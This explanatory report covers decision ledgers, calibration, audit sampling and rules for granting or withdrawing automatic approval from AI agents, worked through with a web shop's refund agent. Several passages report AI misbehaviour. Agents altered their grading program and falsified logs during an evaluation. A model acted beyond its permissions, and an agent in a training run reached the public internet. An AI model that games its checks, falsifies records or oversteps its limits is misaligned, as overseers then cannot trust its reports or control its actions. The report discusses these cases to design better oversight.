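Like accuracy, the Brier score can mislead when failures are rare. If 0.5% of actions are bad, an agent that gives every action a 99.5% chance of success scores about 0.005 without identifying any of the bad ones. A team should therefore compare an agent's score with what a constant forecast would get on the same action class. It should also record how much harm each failure caused, since a broken test tool and a broken payment page count the same in the Brier score.

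### Why the prediction has to come first

The agent must record each prediction before the outcome is known. Otherwise, it could give 100% to the eight successes and 0% to the two failures, for a perfect score of 0. The prediction must also come before the work starts. In an experiment by Kaddour and colleagues, one agent read a coding task and gave it a 45% chance of success. After another agent wrote a solution, a reviewing agent found it plausible and gave it an 82% chance, but the solution failed. For all three models tested, estimates made before the work were slightly better at separating successes from failures than estimates made afterward, though the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

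The team has to define success in advance too. Otherwise, it could decide afterwards that a reversed update was a partial success because the new version worked for 12 days. The definition also has to allow for random variation in outcomes. *DreamLedger* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a ledger for robots that act on a model's predictions. When a robot arm pushed an object, random contact effects shifted the object's final position by about 3.4 cm. If the ledger had counted only predictions within 2.5 cm as correct, even an accurate model would have failed about half the time.

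A date on an entry doesn't prove that the prediction came first, because whoever controls the ledger may be able to write any date. B points out that a signature added when someone retrieves an entry proves only what the ledger contained at that moment. Matching records in two systems don't prove the order either. Dogru's check compares content and reference numbers, so it would accept a message dated before the decision that allowed it.

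B's solution is a code created only when the decision is made. The ledger could issue the code when it stores the agent's prediction, and the installer could require it before running. Each code should work only once, because otherwise a single decision could cover any number of updates. It should also expire, so that the agent can't use an old approval months later.

### The outcomes that nobody sees

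If an engineer denies an update, nobody learns whether it would have broken the shop. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues named this the selective labels problem (*The Selective Labels Problem*, 2017). It is common outside computing. As *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020) explains, a bank learns whether an applicant would repay a loan only by making it, and an employer sees how someone performs only after hiring them.

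The missing outcomes can greatly affect the estimated failure rate. Suppose engineers review 1,000 updates and deny 40, and 10 of the 960 they approve later fail. If all 1,000 had run, between 10 and 50 could have failed, a rate of 1% to 5%. The 960 known outcomes can't narrow this range much, because the engineers probably had a reason to deny the other 40.

That reason may not be in the ledger. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) warns that human decision-makers often know things that aren't in the data. An engineer might refuse a routine update because a colleague mentioned a big sale starting the next morning. In the ledger, the update would look just like others that succeeded, and a rule based on those entries would approve it.

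*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) argues that standard corrections for biased samples often fail when past decisions determine which outcomes are observed, even if the data include everything the experts saw. It suggests filling in some of the missing outcomes using cases on which experts consistently agree. If every engineer refuses a certain kind of update, the team could record it as harmful, but the ledger would then also contain any mistake the engineers share.

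Once updates are approved automatically, the team still sees whether someone reverses one, but it no longer learns which ones an engineer would have refused. A security weakness that a careful reviewer would have noticed may stay out of the ledger until an attacker finds it.

### Filling the gaps before promotion

A shadow run gives the team the rule's verdict and the engineer's verdict on the same requests, but it can't supply every outcome:

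| | Rule would approve | Rule would deny |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer approves | Outcome known | Outcome known |
| Engineer denies | Outcome unknown | Outcome unknown |

The requests that the engineer denies but the rule would approve matter most, because they would run for the first time after promotion. The team could try these updates on a copy of the shop with no real customers. If mistakes are easy to undo, it could also let a few of the updates, chosen at random, run in the real shop. Li and colleagues used a ledger to decide which predictions robots should not rely on. Random audits showed that these predictions were indeed wrong more often.

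Differences between reviewers can supply more of the missing outcomes. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) uses the fact that a case one person denies might have gone to someone who would have approved it. Suppose the team assigns 2,000 updates at random to two engineers. Ana approves 900 of her 1,000, and 5 fail. Ben approves 960 of his, and 11 fail. If Ben would approve everything Ana would, his 60 extra approvals account for about 6 extra failures, so updates that Ana would deny and Ben would approve fail about 10% of the time. The estimate is rough because the failure counts are small, but the team gets it without running anything that both engineers would deny.

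### What a sampled audit can find

If a share q of the automatically approved actions are bad, a sampled audit of n actions contains at least one of them with probability

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

With q = 0.5% and n = 200, the chance that an audit includes at least one bad action is 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 63%. More than a third of such audits would contain no bad action. To raise the chance to 95%, the team would have to review about 600 actions.

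Even this assumes that the auditor recognises every bad action. For an imperfect auditor, multiply q by the share they catch:

| Share of bad actions the auditor catches | Chance of finding at least one in 200 |
|---|---|
| 100% | 63% |
| 50% | 39% |
| 13.6% | 13% |

The last row uses the catch rate of the paid testers in Anthropic's study. An auditor with a catch rate that low would probably find nothing in 200 actions, and the team might take this as evidence of safety. The team can check its auditors by adding a few known bad actions to the ones they review.

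A team can use the ledger's predictions to help choose which updates to audit. Suppose 50 of 10,000 updates are bad, and 40 of those are among the 1,000 with the lowest predicted chance of success. A random sample of 100 from these 1,000 has about a 98% chance of including a bad one. The team should still sample the other 9,000, in case the agent was confident that some bad updates would succeed.

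It then has to weight the results. If it audits 100 updates from each group and finds 4 bad ones among the risky updates and none among the rest, the raw rate is 4 in 200, or 2%. But the risky group makes up only a tenth of all updates, so the estimated rate for all 10,000 is 0.4%.

When reviewers fix the mistakes they find, the ledger needs to record each action's outcome both before and after correction. *Minimal Oversight* (2026) proposes tracking the agent's success rate before correction separately from the quality of the final output. If an agent gets 90 of 100 updates right and a reviewer repairs 8 of the other 10, the final success rate is 98%. A team that recorded only the 98% might stop the reviews without expecting the rate to fall to 90%.

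### Late and disputed outcomes

Harm can take time to appear. If 2% of updates eventually fail but only 40% of those failures appear in the first week, 1,000 updates will show 8 failures after a week and 20 in the end. A team that compared last week's updates with last year's would wrongly conclude that the agent had improved. The team should compare outcomes at the same age, such as 30 days after each update.

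The check also has to come late enough to catch the harm that matters. RADAR's 60-day record at Meta can't show a fault that takes three months to appear. The ledger must also keep its entries long enough. DDSE requires keeping them for at least 180 days, while the specification written around Every moves them to an archive after 90 days.

Checking too early can also make an agent look worse if the team counts unfinished work as failed. B cites a measurement in which a deadline was too short for about three quarters of long-running work. He suggests writing an entry whenever an action enters a new state, such as "waiting for the 30-day check", so that the team doesn't mistake a missing outcome for a final one.

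Some outcomes never reach the ledger. Schrock therefore keeps missing evidence separate from failure and forbids an agent to simply repeat an action whose result is unknown, since that could send a payment twice. Abak similarly notes in *Evidence Requirements for Agent Control Delivery and Outcome Reconciliation* (2026) that a stop command may have arrived even if no confirmation comes back.

A team can handle unknown outcomes by calculating the success rate in the best and worst cases. If 90 of 100 updates succeed, 4 fail and the other 6 have unknown outcomes, the success rate is between 90% (if all 6 failed) and 96% (if all 6 succeeded). Leaving out the unknown cases would give 95.7%, which is close to the best case.

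People may also disagree about what caused a failure. Payments might stop an hour after the agent updates the library and ten minutes after an engineer changes the firewall. Li and colleagues had a similar problem, because a robot's prediction can look wrong when the robot has misjudged its own position. Their ledger accepts an outcome only when the position estimate is reliable, allows for known measurement error, discards outcomes it still can't attribute to a cause, and reports how many it discarded.

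Discarding disputed cases is risky in a company because serious failures often have several causes, which makes them the hardest to attribute. It would be safer to keep disputed cases in the ledger and calculate the agent's failure rate twice, once counting all of them against the agent and once counting none.

### When the agent grades itself

The easiest way to record outcomes is to let the agent do it. Agno's *Decision Logs*, the documentation for a software framework, describes one function an agent uses to record its decision and another that records what happened. Each agent in the Every design also writes its own entries, including the outcome.

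Wrongly recorded outcomes can make the scores misleading. If the library agent recorded its two failed updates as successes, its Brier score would fall from 0.1825 to 0.0025, and it would look almost perfectly reliable. The agent may make this mistake honestly, by recording success because the installation finished without errors and never learning about the failed payments.

Agents could also falsify records deliberately. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) mentions agents that altered the program grading them and falsified their own activity logs during an evaluation in July. It compares an agent that decides its own results to a trader who settles their own trades.

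A second model may not be a good replacement. Kaddour and colleagues found that GPT-5.2-Codex rated its own solutions 23 percentage points higher than another model's, while Gemini 3 Pro rated GPT's solutions higher than its own. Both were overconfident whether they were rating their own solutions or another model's. Agreement between models didn't help much. Before any work began, all three models made the same prediction about success or failure on 87% of tasks, but only 13% of these shared predictions were right.

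*Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) similarly argues that an agent's confidence ratings are closer to an execution log than to evidence that its decisions are sound, unless someone outside the agent can check the ratings.

The outcome should come from a source that the agent can't change. For the payment library, this could be the bank's record of completed payments, with an engineer checking any sudden drop. Schrock requires an independent observer to use a different signing key from the party that acted. He also requires the observer to be under separate control, because one company can hold two keys. He warns that an independent meter can still be faulty.

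### The closest test so far

No published study appears to show that decision ledgers improve decisions about which agent actions need human approval. The closest evidence is Li and colleagues' work on robots. Their ledger stores each prediction that a robot relies on, checks it against what the robot later observes, and uses the results to estimate how far to trust similar predictions. The estimate is based on past cases in the same conditions, or on a broader group if there are fewer than 25.

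The robot relies on a prediction if the estimated chance that it is right is high enough. In the simplest version, the threshold is 1 minus the ratio of the cost of another look to the cost of a wrong prediction. If another look costs $1 and a mistake costs $20, the threshold is 95%. This is the same trade-off as in the break-even rule for human review when the reviewer catches every fault.

In simulated manipulation tasks, the share of relied-on predictions that failed was 4.8 percentage points lower (95% interval 0.8 to 8.7) with the ledger than when predictions were refused at random. Both methods refused the same number of predictions, so the difference didn't come from refusing more of them. In navigation tasks, failures became more common when the researchers removed or reset the ledger's history. On a real robot arm, new failures lowered the estimated reliability of one kind of prediction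 below a fixed threshold, and the system stopped relying on that kind before the next action.

These results make it plausible that a record of outcomes can improve routing rules, but the problem is much easier for robots. A camera can often show within seconds where an object ended up, while a bad software update may take weeks to cause trouble, and people may then argue about the cause. The experiments also didn't compare the ledger with human approval. To test that, a company could give the people who set routing rules a ledger for a randomly chosen half of its action classes and an ordinary action log for the rest. After a year, it could compare the harm each half caused and the hours of review each needed.

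## Proposed rules for granting and withdrawing automatic authority

A ledger can show that a routine has worked well so far, but a team still has to decide how far to trust it once nobody is checking. Suppose the web shop also has an agent that answers customers, and Maya in customer support approves its refunds. Over six months she approves nearly every refund below $50, so the shop adds a routing rule that approves those refunds automatically.

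The rule makes no exceptions, so it only roughly copies what Maya did. She made an exception when she noticed a customer coming back for a third refund in a week, or an order that looked odd.

### What can change after promotion

A change in the mix of cases can raise the overall share of unjustified requests even if no kind of request becomes riskier. Suppose 95% of requests concern lost or damaged parcels, of which 1% are unjustified, and 5% concern gift cards, of which 10% are unjustified. Overall, 1.45% of requests are unjustified. If gift card requests grow to half of the total, the share rises to 5.5%.

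Customers can also learn the rule. Someone who wants $120 back may ask for three refunds of $40, and a forum post about easy refunds would attract people who had never asked for one before. Maya's record can't predict how often this will happen, because customers had little reason to do it while she was checking.

Changing the agent's model can change which refunds it proposes. For example, the old model might have proposed a refund only when a customer asked for one, while the new model proposes one for anyone who complains. The rule approves them all because it checks only the amount.

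Finally, the $50 limit caps the loss from one mistake but not the number of mistakes. The shop pays 400 refunds a day, averaging $30 each, or $84,000 a week. A fault affecting every refund could cost the shop that much in a week without any refund exceeding the limit.

Four proposals from 2026 address parts of this problem. None appears to have been tested on live work, so applying them to the refund rule can expose their gaps but can't show how well they would perform.

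### Tiers that an agent earns one at a time

Bara (2026), in *HAIF*, proposes the Human-AI Integration Framework for teams that share their work with AI. It has four tiers of autonomy, and an agent can move up only after a minimum number of work cycles at its current tier:

| Tier | What people do | Cycles before promotion |
|---|---|---|
| 1, Assisted | Do the work with AI support | 3 |
| 2, Supervised | Review every output before delivery | 5 |
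| 3, Monitored | Check a sample afterwards, 20% to begin with | 8 |
| 4, Bounded | Watch the limits, handle exceptions and audit periodically | None |

With two-week cycles, an agent needs at least 32 weeks to get from Tier 1 to Tier 4. It also needs an error rate below the tier's threshold and no critical errors in the evaluation period, and the team must have capacity for the checks the new tier requires.

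The highest tier available depends on how well defined the task is, how easily someone can verify the output, how much damage an error would do, and how well the AI has done this particular task before. A well-defined, easily verified task with a mature record qualifies for Tier 4 if errors do little damage, Tier 3 if they do moderate damage and Tier 2 if they do a lot.

A single refund under $50 does little damage, so the rule could reach Tier 4 if refunds were easy to verify. But checking whether a parcel really arrived broken takes some effort, so verifiability is medium. Bara's matrix has no row for a well-defined task with medium verifiability and a mature record. The nearest row, for a less mature record, gives Tier 3. Tier 3 seems better here because a sampled audit could reveal the growing share of gift cards.

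HAIF rates the damage from one output at a time, so it can miss the combined loss from thousands of small refunds. Counting cycles, like Meta's 60-day record for runbooks, also doesn't account for the number of cases. Eight clean cycles are much stronger evidence at 400 refunds a day than at two, so the team should set a minimum number of cases as well as cycles.

HAIF also calls for a delegation registry, a table that lists each type of task with its current tier, owner, evidence and date of last review. The owner is a named person who is accountable for the output even at Tier 4, so for refunds it would be clear who has to act if something goes wrong. The registry has no column for the model version, although a change of model could make much of the evidence obsolete. The team could easily add one, along with a rule that a new model goes back to Tier 2 until it has its own record.

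Bara illustrates HAIF with an invented software team and describes the cycle counts and sampling rates as reasoned estimates that still need testing. In the example, a 15% sample misses one faulty test, which turns up later, so the team raises the sampling rate to 25%. The team also moves documentation down to Tier 1 because the AI's drafts needed too much revision. The example shows how the procedure would work, but not whether it would reduce real teams' mistakes.

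### Authority that follows the evidence

HAIF changes an agent's authority in steps. Dixon (2026), in *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty*, instead recalculates it at every decision. The method is meant for high-stakes decisions in fields such as finance, healthcare and manufacturing. It mixes the AI's recommendation with one from an established process:

decision = a × AI recommendation + (1 − a) × established recommendation.

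The weight a is the AI's authority, from 0 to 1. If the AI recommends putting 80% of a portfolio in shares, the established process recommends 40%, and a = 0.25, the portfolio holds 50% in shares.

The policy keeps a running estimate of which hidden state the world is in, such as a calm or a falling market, and updates it with Bayes' rule as evidence arrives. It then chooses a to maximise the following score, added up over time with later periods counting for less:

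expected return − λ₁ × risk − λ₂ × a × BaR − λ₃ × (distance from the established recommendation)² − λ₄ × cost of intervening.

Each λ is a weight that the organisation sets. A cautious organisation would choose a large λ₂, which makes it expensive to give the AI authority when BaR is high. BaR stands for Belief-at-Risk:

BaR = H × (1 + D) × C.

H measures how uncertain the organisation is about the current state, from 0 (certain) to 1 (completely uncertain). D measures how much its beliefs have changed since the last decision, and C is the expected loss given those beliefs.

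For the refund rule, the two states could be normal business and a wave of fraud. Suppose the loss per refund is $1 in normal times and $20 in a wave, and the shop's estimate of the chance of a wave rises over three days:

| Day | Chance of a fraud wave | H | D | C | BaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 10%, unchanged from Sunday | 0.47 | 0 | $2.90 | 1.4 |
| Tuesday | 50% | 1 | 0.51 | $10.50 | 15.9 |
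| Wednesday | 99% | 0.08 | 0.64 | $19.81 | 2.6 |

On Tuesday, BaR rises sharply, as it should. On Wednesday, the shop is almost sure it faces a fraud wave, yet BaR falls by more than 80% because the formula multiplies everything else by uncertainty. Certainty about a disaster would therefore give a BaR of zero. The return and risk terms in the score may still reduce the agent's authority, but a shop shouldn't use BaR alone as an alarm. Dixon allows for other formulas, and one that adds the expected loss separately would avoid this problem.

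Refunds also fit the mixing formula badly, because half a refund is rarely the right answer to a doubtful claim. The shop could instead treat *a* as the share of requests that the agent decides alone. The policy can respond to new customer behaviour only if one of its hidden states represents that behaviour, so someone has to anticipate the fraud wave.

In simulated markets, Dixon compared the policy with five simpler ones. The table gives each policy's average score over 100 simulations:

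| Quality of the AI | Dixon's policy | Best simpler policy |
|---|---|---|
| Persistently poor | −0.0022 | −0.0016 |
| Unstable | 0.0482 | 0.0389 |
| Improving | 0.0557 | 0.0077 |
| High | 0.0472 | −0.0042 |

The policy came first in three of the four settings. But the score rewards the same balance of value and governance risk that the policy is designed to find, which gives it an advantage. On return relative to risk, its average rank only matched that of a simple confidence threshold.

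In a separate set of simulations, the policy turned an average annual loss of 2.5% into a gain of 5.6% when the AI failed partway through, but cut annual growth from 8.9% to 6.1% when the AI was reliable throughout. An organisation that doesn't know which kind of AI it has might well accept slower growth to avoid the risk of a loss.

Dixon also replayed the policy on past market data with stored AI outputs. Changing only the AI's stated confidence had no effect on its authority, because the score doesn't include stated confidence. This is sensible, since agents can be overconfident. Moving from a degraded version of the AI's evidence to the original raised its authority from 0.26 to 0.76, but the Sharpe ratio, a measure of return relative to risk, fell from 1.54 to −0.08. Before using such a policy, a team should check that its measure of evidence quality predicts good outcomes.

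### More certainty for more serious actions

Armesto and Kolb (2026), in *Toward a Science of Intent*, define a delegation envelope, the set of actions an agent may take without asking. An action belongs in the envelope if it meets four conditions. For a refund, these could be:

- The customer is really asking for a refund on this order.
- A current delivery record supports the claim.
- The money goes back to the original card through the approved tool.
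- The agent's role permits a refund of this size.

An agent often can't be sure that all four hold, so the action runs only if

P(all four conditions hold) ≥ t(s),

where s is the severity of the action and t is a threshold that never falls as severity rises. If each condition has a 98% chance of holding and the chances are independent, all four hold 92% of the time (0.98⁴). With a threshold of 90% for a $5 refund and 95% for a $45 refund, the agent would pay the $5 and ask about the $45.

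Armesto and Kolb leave the threshold to the organisation. One way to set it is to use the cost-loss model from the start of the report, which justifies skipping review when the agent's chance of being right is at least 1 minus the ratio of the review's cost to the loss from a mistake. If a review costs $1 and catches every mistake, and a wrong refund loses the whole amount, a 92% chance of being right justifies skipping review only for refunds up to about $13. The shop's $50 limit would be too high unless the agent were right about 98% of the time.

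The envelope handles a change in the mix of cases better than the original rule because it checks each request. For example, a refund claim for a gift card would fail the evidence condition because a gift card has no delivery record. A change of model is harder to handle, because if the new model supplies the probabilities and is overconfident, every refund may clear the threshold.

Three refunds of $40 on a $120 order could each pass as well. Armesto and Kolb therefore require a separate check on the whole sequence of actions, including their combined risk and whether one person both drafted and approved a payment. The shop could limit refunds per order, per customer and per day. The proposal allows such limits but doesn't set their amounts.

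It also comes closest to a test for when a routine is ready to become a policy. The routine must be frequent, have stable written conditions, and meet them often enough even after allowing for statistical uncertainty. The team must be able to monitor it and to reverse or contain foreseeable failures. The routine must also give stable results when conditions change slightly. For refunds, the team could reword a request without changing its meaning and check that the decision stays the same, then remove the delivery record and check that the agent stops. A team that skips these steps risks what Armesto and Kolb call "premature internalization", such as an agent silently reusing an outdated pattern of approval.

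The paper is a conceptual proposal and reports no experiment. It suggests an experiment on software changes, travel or purchasing, and customer support that would compare written conditions with giving the model more time to think. Two of its proposed measures would suit the refund rule: the share of unauthorised actions that ran without anyone being asked, and the share of authorised actions that the agent needlessly sent to a person.

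### Spending caps and temporary permissions

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) separates an agent's record from the authority it receives. Reputation is the agent's public, verifiable history, while trust is the private judgement of whoever delegates a particular task. An agent with an excellent reputation may therefore still not meet the demands of a high-stakes task.

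The Google DeepMind framework is meant for markets in which agents hire other agents, but much of it would suit the shop. A new agent would start with a low cap on transaction value and mandatory human oversight, and both could loosen as it earned trust. It could hold a standing permission for routine, reversible tasks. It would get access for a high-stakes task only when needed and only for as long as the task lasted, with human approval where appropriate. If it handed part of a task to another agent, it could pass on only the permissions that part required.

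Tomašev and colleagues point out that an agent can raise its reputation by accepting only easy tasks. The refund agent might handle 10,000 claims for lost parcels almost perfectly and pass every doubtful gift card to Maya. Its overall record would then be little evidence that it could judge gift cards itself. The researchers suggest credentials for specific skills instead of a single score, so the shop would keep separate records for parcels and gift cards.

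A cap on each transaction doesn't stop a customer from splitting a claim, so the shop would need a cap on the total too. Tomašev and colleagues add an automatic circuit breaker, which cancels an agent's permissions and any it has passed on if its reputation drops suddenly or a monitor detects suspicious behaviour. This would be the quickest of the four proposals to react if a new model began refunding everyone who complained, provided the monitor noticed. But the framework has many parts, and the researchers don't report trying them together.

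### Why taking authority back is difficult

Someone usually supports making an action automatic, because it saves time that a manager can measure. The harm that a review would have prevented is much harder to see. Bara expects productivity pressure to steadily increase delegation, and argues that oversight gets harder to justify as AI improves, just when a failure would matter more. The person who proposed the refund rule may also see withdrawing it as admitting failure.

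HAIF therefore makes demotion much easier than promotion. A critical error triggers demotion immediately, as does an error rate above the threshold for two cycles in a row. Any team member can also demote a task without approval. At the shop, Maya could stop automatic refunds as soon as she saw three suspicious gift cards, and the team could discuss the decision afterwards. Under a similarly quick rule, Meta's RADAR returns a runbook to human review after a production incident.

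Waiting for two bad cycles avoids many false alarms. Suppose the shop audits 100 refunds per cycle and sets the threshold at 2%, so three errors exceed it. If the true error rate is 1%, a single cycle exceeds the threshold about 8% of the time by chance, but two in a row do so only 0.6% of the time. If the true rate rises to 5%, two bad cycles in a row are 78% likely. But waiting also lets errors continue. At a 5% error rate and 400 refunds a day, about 560 wrong refunds would go out in four weeks, costing nearly $17,000. A daily spending cap can limit the losses in the meantime.

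Demotion also requires people to take the work back. If each refund takes a minute to review, 400 a day take almost seven hours, and Maya may have moved to another job. HAIF moves a task down a tier if the team lacks the capacity to check it, even though the lower tier usually needs more checking. The team would then have to process fewer refunds or let customers wait. It should decide which to do before promoting the task, while there is still time to hire someone.

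Reviewers also need to remember how to do the job. Bara recommends occasional cycles of work without AI, and Tomašev and colleagues suggest giving people some tasks that an agent could have done. Maya's replacement could decide 20 refunds a week without the agent's help. If the agent decided the same refunds separately, the shop could also compare the two sets of decisions.

Instead of withdrawing automatic authority from the whole class, a team can sometimes add a condition, such as that the customer has had no other refund this month. Armesto and Kolb prove that stricter conditions can only shrink the envelope, as long as the set of possible actions stays the same. The guarantee fails if the team also gives the agent a new tool, such as one for issuing store credit.

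### How OpenAI paused a model and restored access

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company withdrew a model's authority and later restored part of it. OpenAI had given staff limited access to the model, which was trained to work on difficult problems for long periods. The model took unwanted actions beyond its instructions and permissions, and the company paused access.

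Pausing the model went further than demotion, which would have let it continue with human approval. OpenAI acted on failures that its existing evaluations hadn't covered, rather than on an error rate, so a threshold based on those evaluations could not have helped. A delegation policy needs to let people stop an agent over a problem that nobody thought to measure.

Before restoring access, OpenAI built new evaluations from the failures, trained the model further, and gave users more visibility and control. It also added a monitor that examines each session as a whole and, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI briefly hit pause on a powerful AI model*, can stop the session if the model tries to get around its limits. The shop needs similar monitoring because each $40 refund may look harmless until someone views all three together.

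OpenAI restored only limited access and continued monitoring. That was sensible, because evaluations built from known failures can show that the model no longer repeats them, but they are weaker evidence about new ones. OpenAI warned that tests before deployment can't fully match real use. It also said the small, monitored deployment made it possible to find the problems and pause. A company that has already given an agent to every customer would find it much harder to do either.

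In September 2026, after an agent in a training run reached the public internet, OpenAI stopped the run and then paused other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that its safety case, the argument for why the work was safe enough, had relied on the assumptions that the model couldn't reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. OpenAI said the pause would last until it had confirmed that the gap was closed and had tested the system further against attacks.

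These conditions are clearer than those in most of the policies described so far. They specify which assumption failed and what has to happen before work resumes. The shop could do the same by writing down that its rule assumes few gift cards, one refund per order and a particular model version. If any of these assumptions stopped being true, the rule would no longer apply, even if nobody had yet found a bad refund.

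Detecting a problem quickly does not ensure that the agent stops quickly. Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* reports that monitoring detected the September incident after about 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later, but the run stopped only after about two and a half hours. OpenAI then revised its response procedures. If the refund agent paid out $40 every second, it would lose about $43,000 in 18 minutes and $360,000 in two and a half hours. Whoever receives the alert needs the authority to stop the agent, or the system should stop it automatically and let people decide when to restart it.

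Mediafax also reports that OpenAI found other cases, and that its monitoring had underrated the severity of some. A demotion rule based on alerts would have missed those.

### Actions that a good record does not release

For some actions, no realistic track record is long enough to justify automatic approval. Suppose an agent could delete a customer database with no backup, at a cost of $1 million, and a $1 review catches 90% of mistakes. Under the break-even rule, review is worth its cost unless fewer than one deletion in 900,000 is harmful. Showing that would take about 2.7 million deletions without a mistake, and no organization deletes databases that often.

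HAIF caps tasks at Tier 2 when an error could do great damage, so a person reviews each output however good the record is. Tomašev and colleagues require agents to get explicit confirmation before irreversible or high-consequence actions. They also warn against including people merely to take the blame, without real control over the outcome. An approval gate for a deletion should therefore show what will be lost and give the reviewer time to check. Better still, the shop could make and test a backup first, so that the deletion can be reversed.

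The law can also require human involvement regardless of the error rate. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's own example is the automatic refusal of an online loan application. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by EU or national law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Where the exception is a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

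A person who clicks "approve" on everything doesn't keep a decision outside Article 22. European data protection authorities said in 2018 guidelines that human involvement has to be meaningful and come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. An organisation that relies on human approval to stay outside Article 22 therefore has a legal reason to measure whether its reviewers ever disagree with the system.

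Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers systems that the act classes as high-risk, including many used in hiring, credit scoring and medical devices. Their makers must design them so that people can understand the system's limits, notice when they are relying on its output too much, override that output and stop the system. The article doesn't generally require a person to approve each action. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, where two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

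These duties don't apply yet. The EU postponed them in July 2026, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses the act lists as high-risk, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices. Article 22 of the GDPR has applied since 2018.

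A refund under $50 will rarely have effects serious enough for Article 22, and customer refunds aren't on the AI Act's high-risk list. But the shop might extend the rule so that the agent also closes the accounts of customers who ask for too many refunds. Closing an account could significantly affect someone who depends on it, for example to sell their own goods through the shop, so the shop would have to consider Article 22 before letting the agent decide alone.
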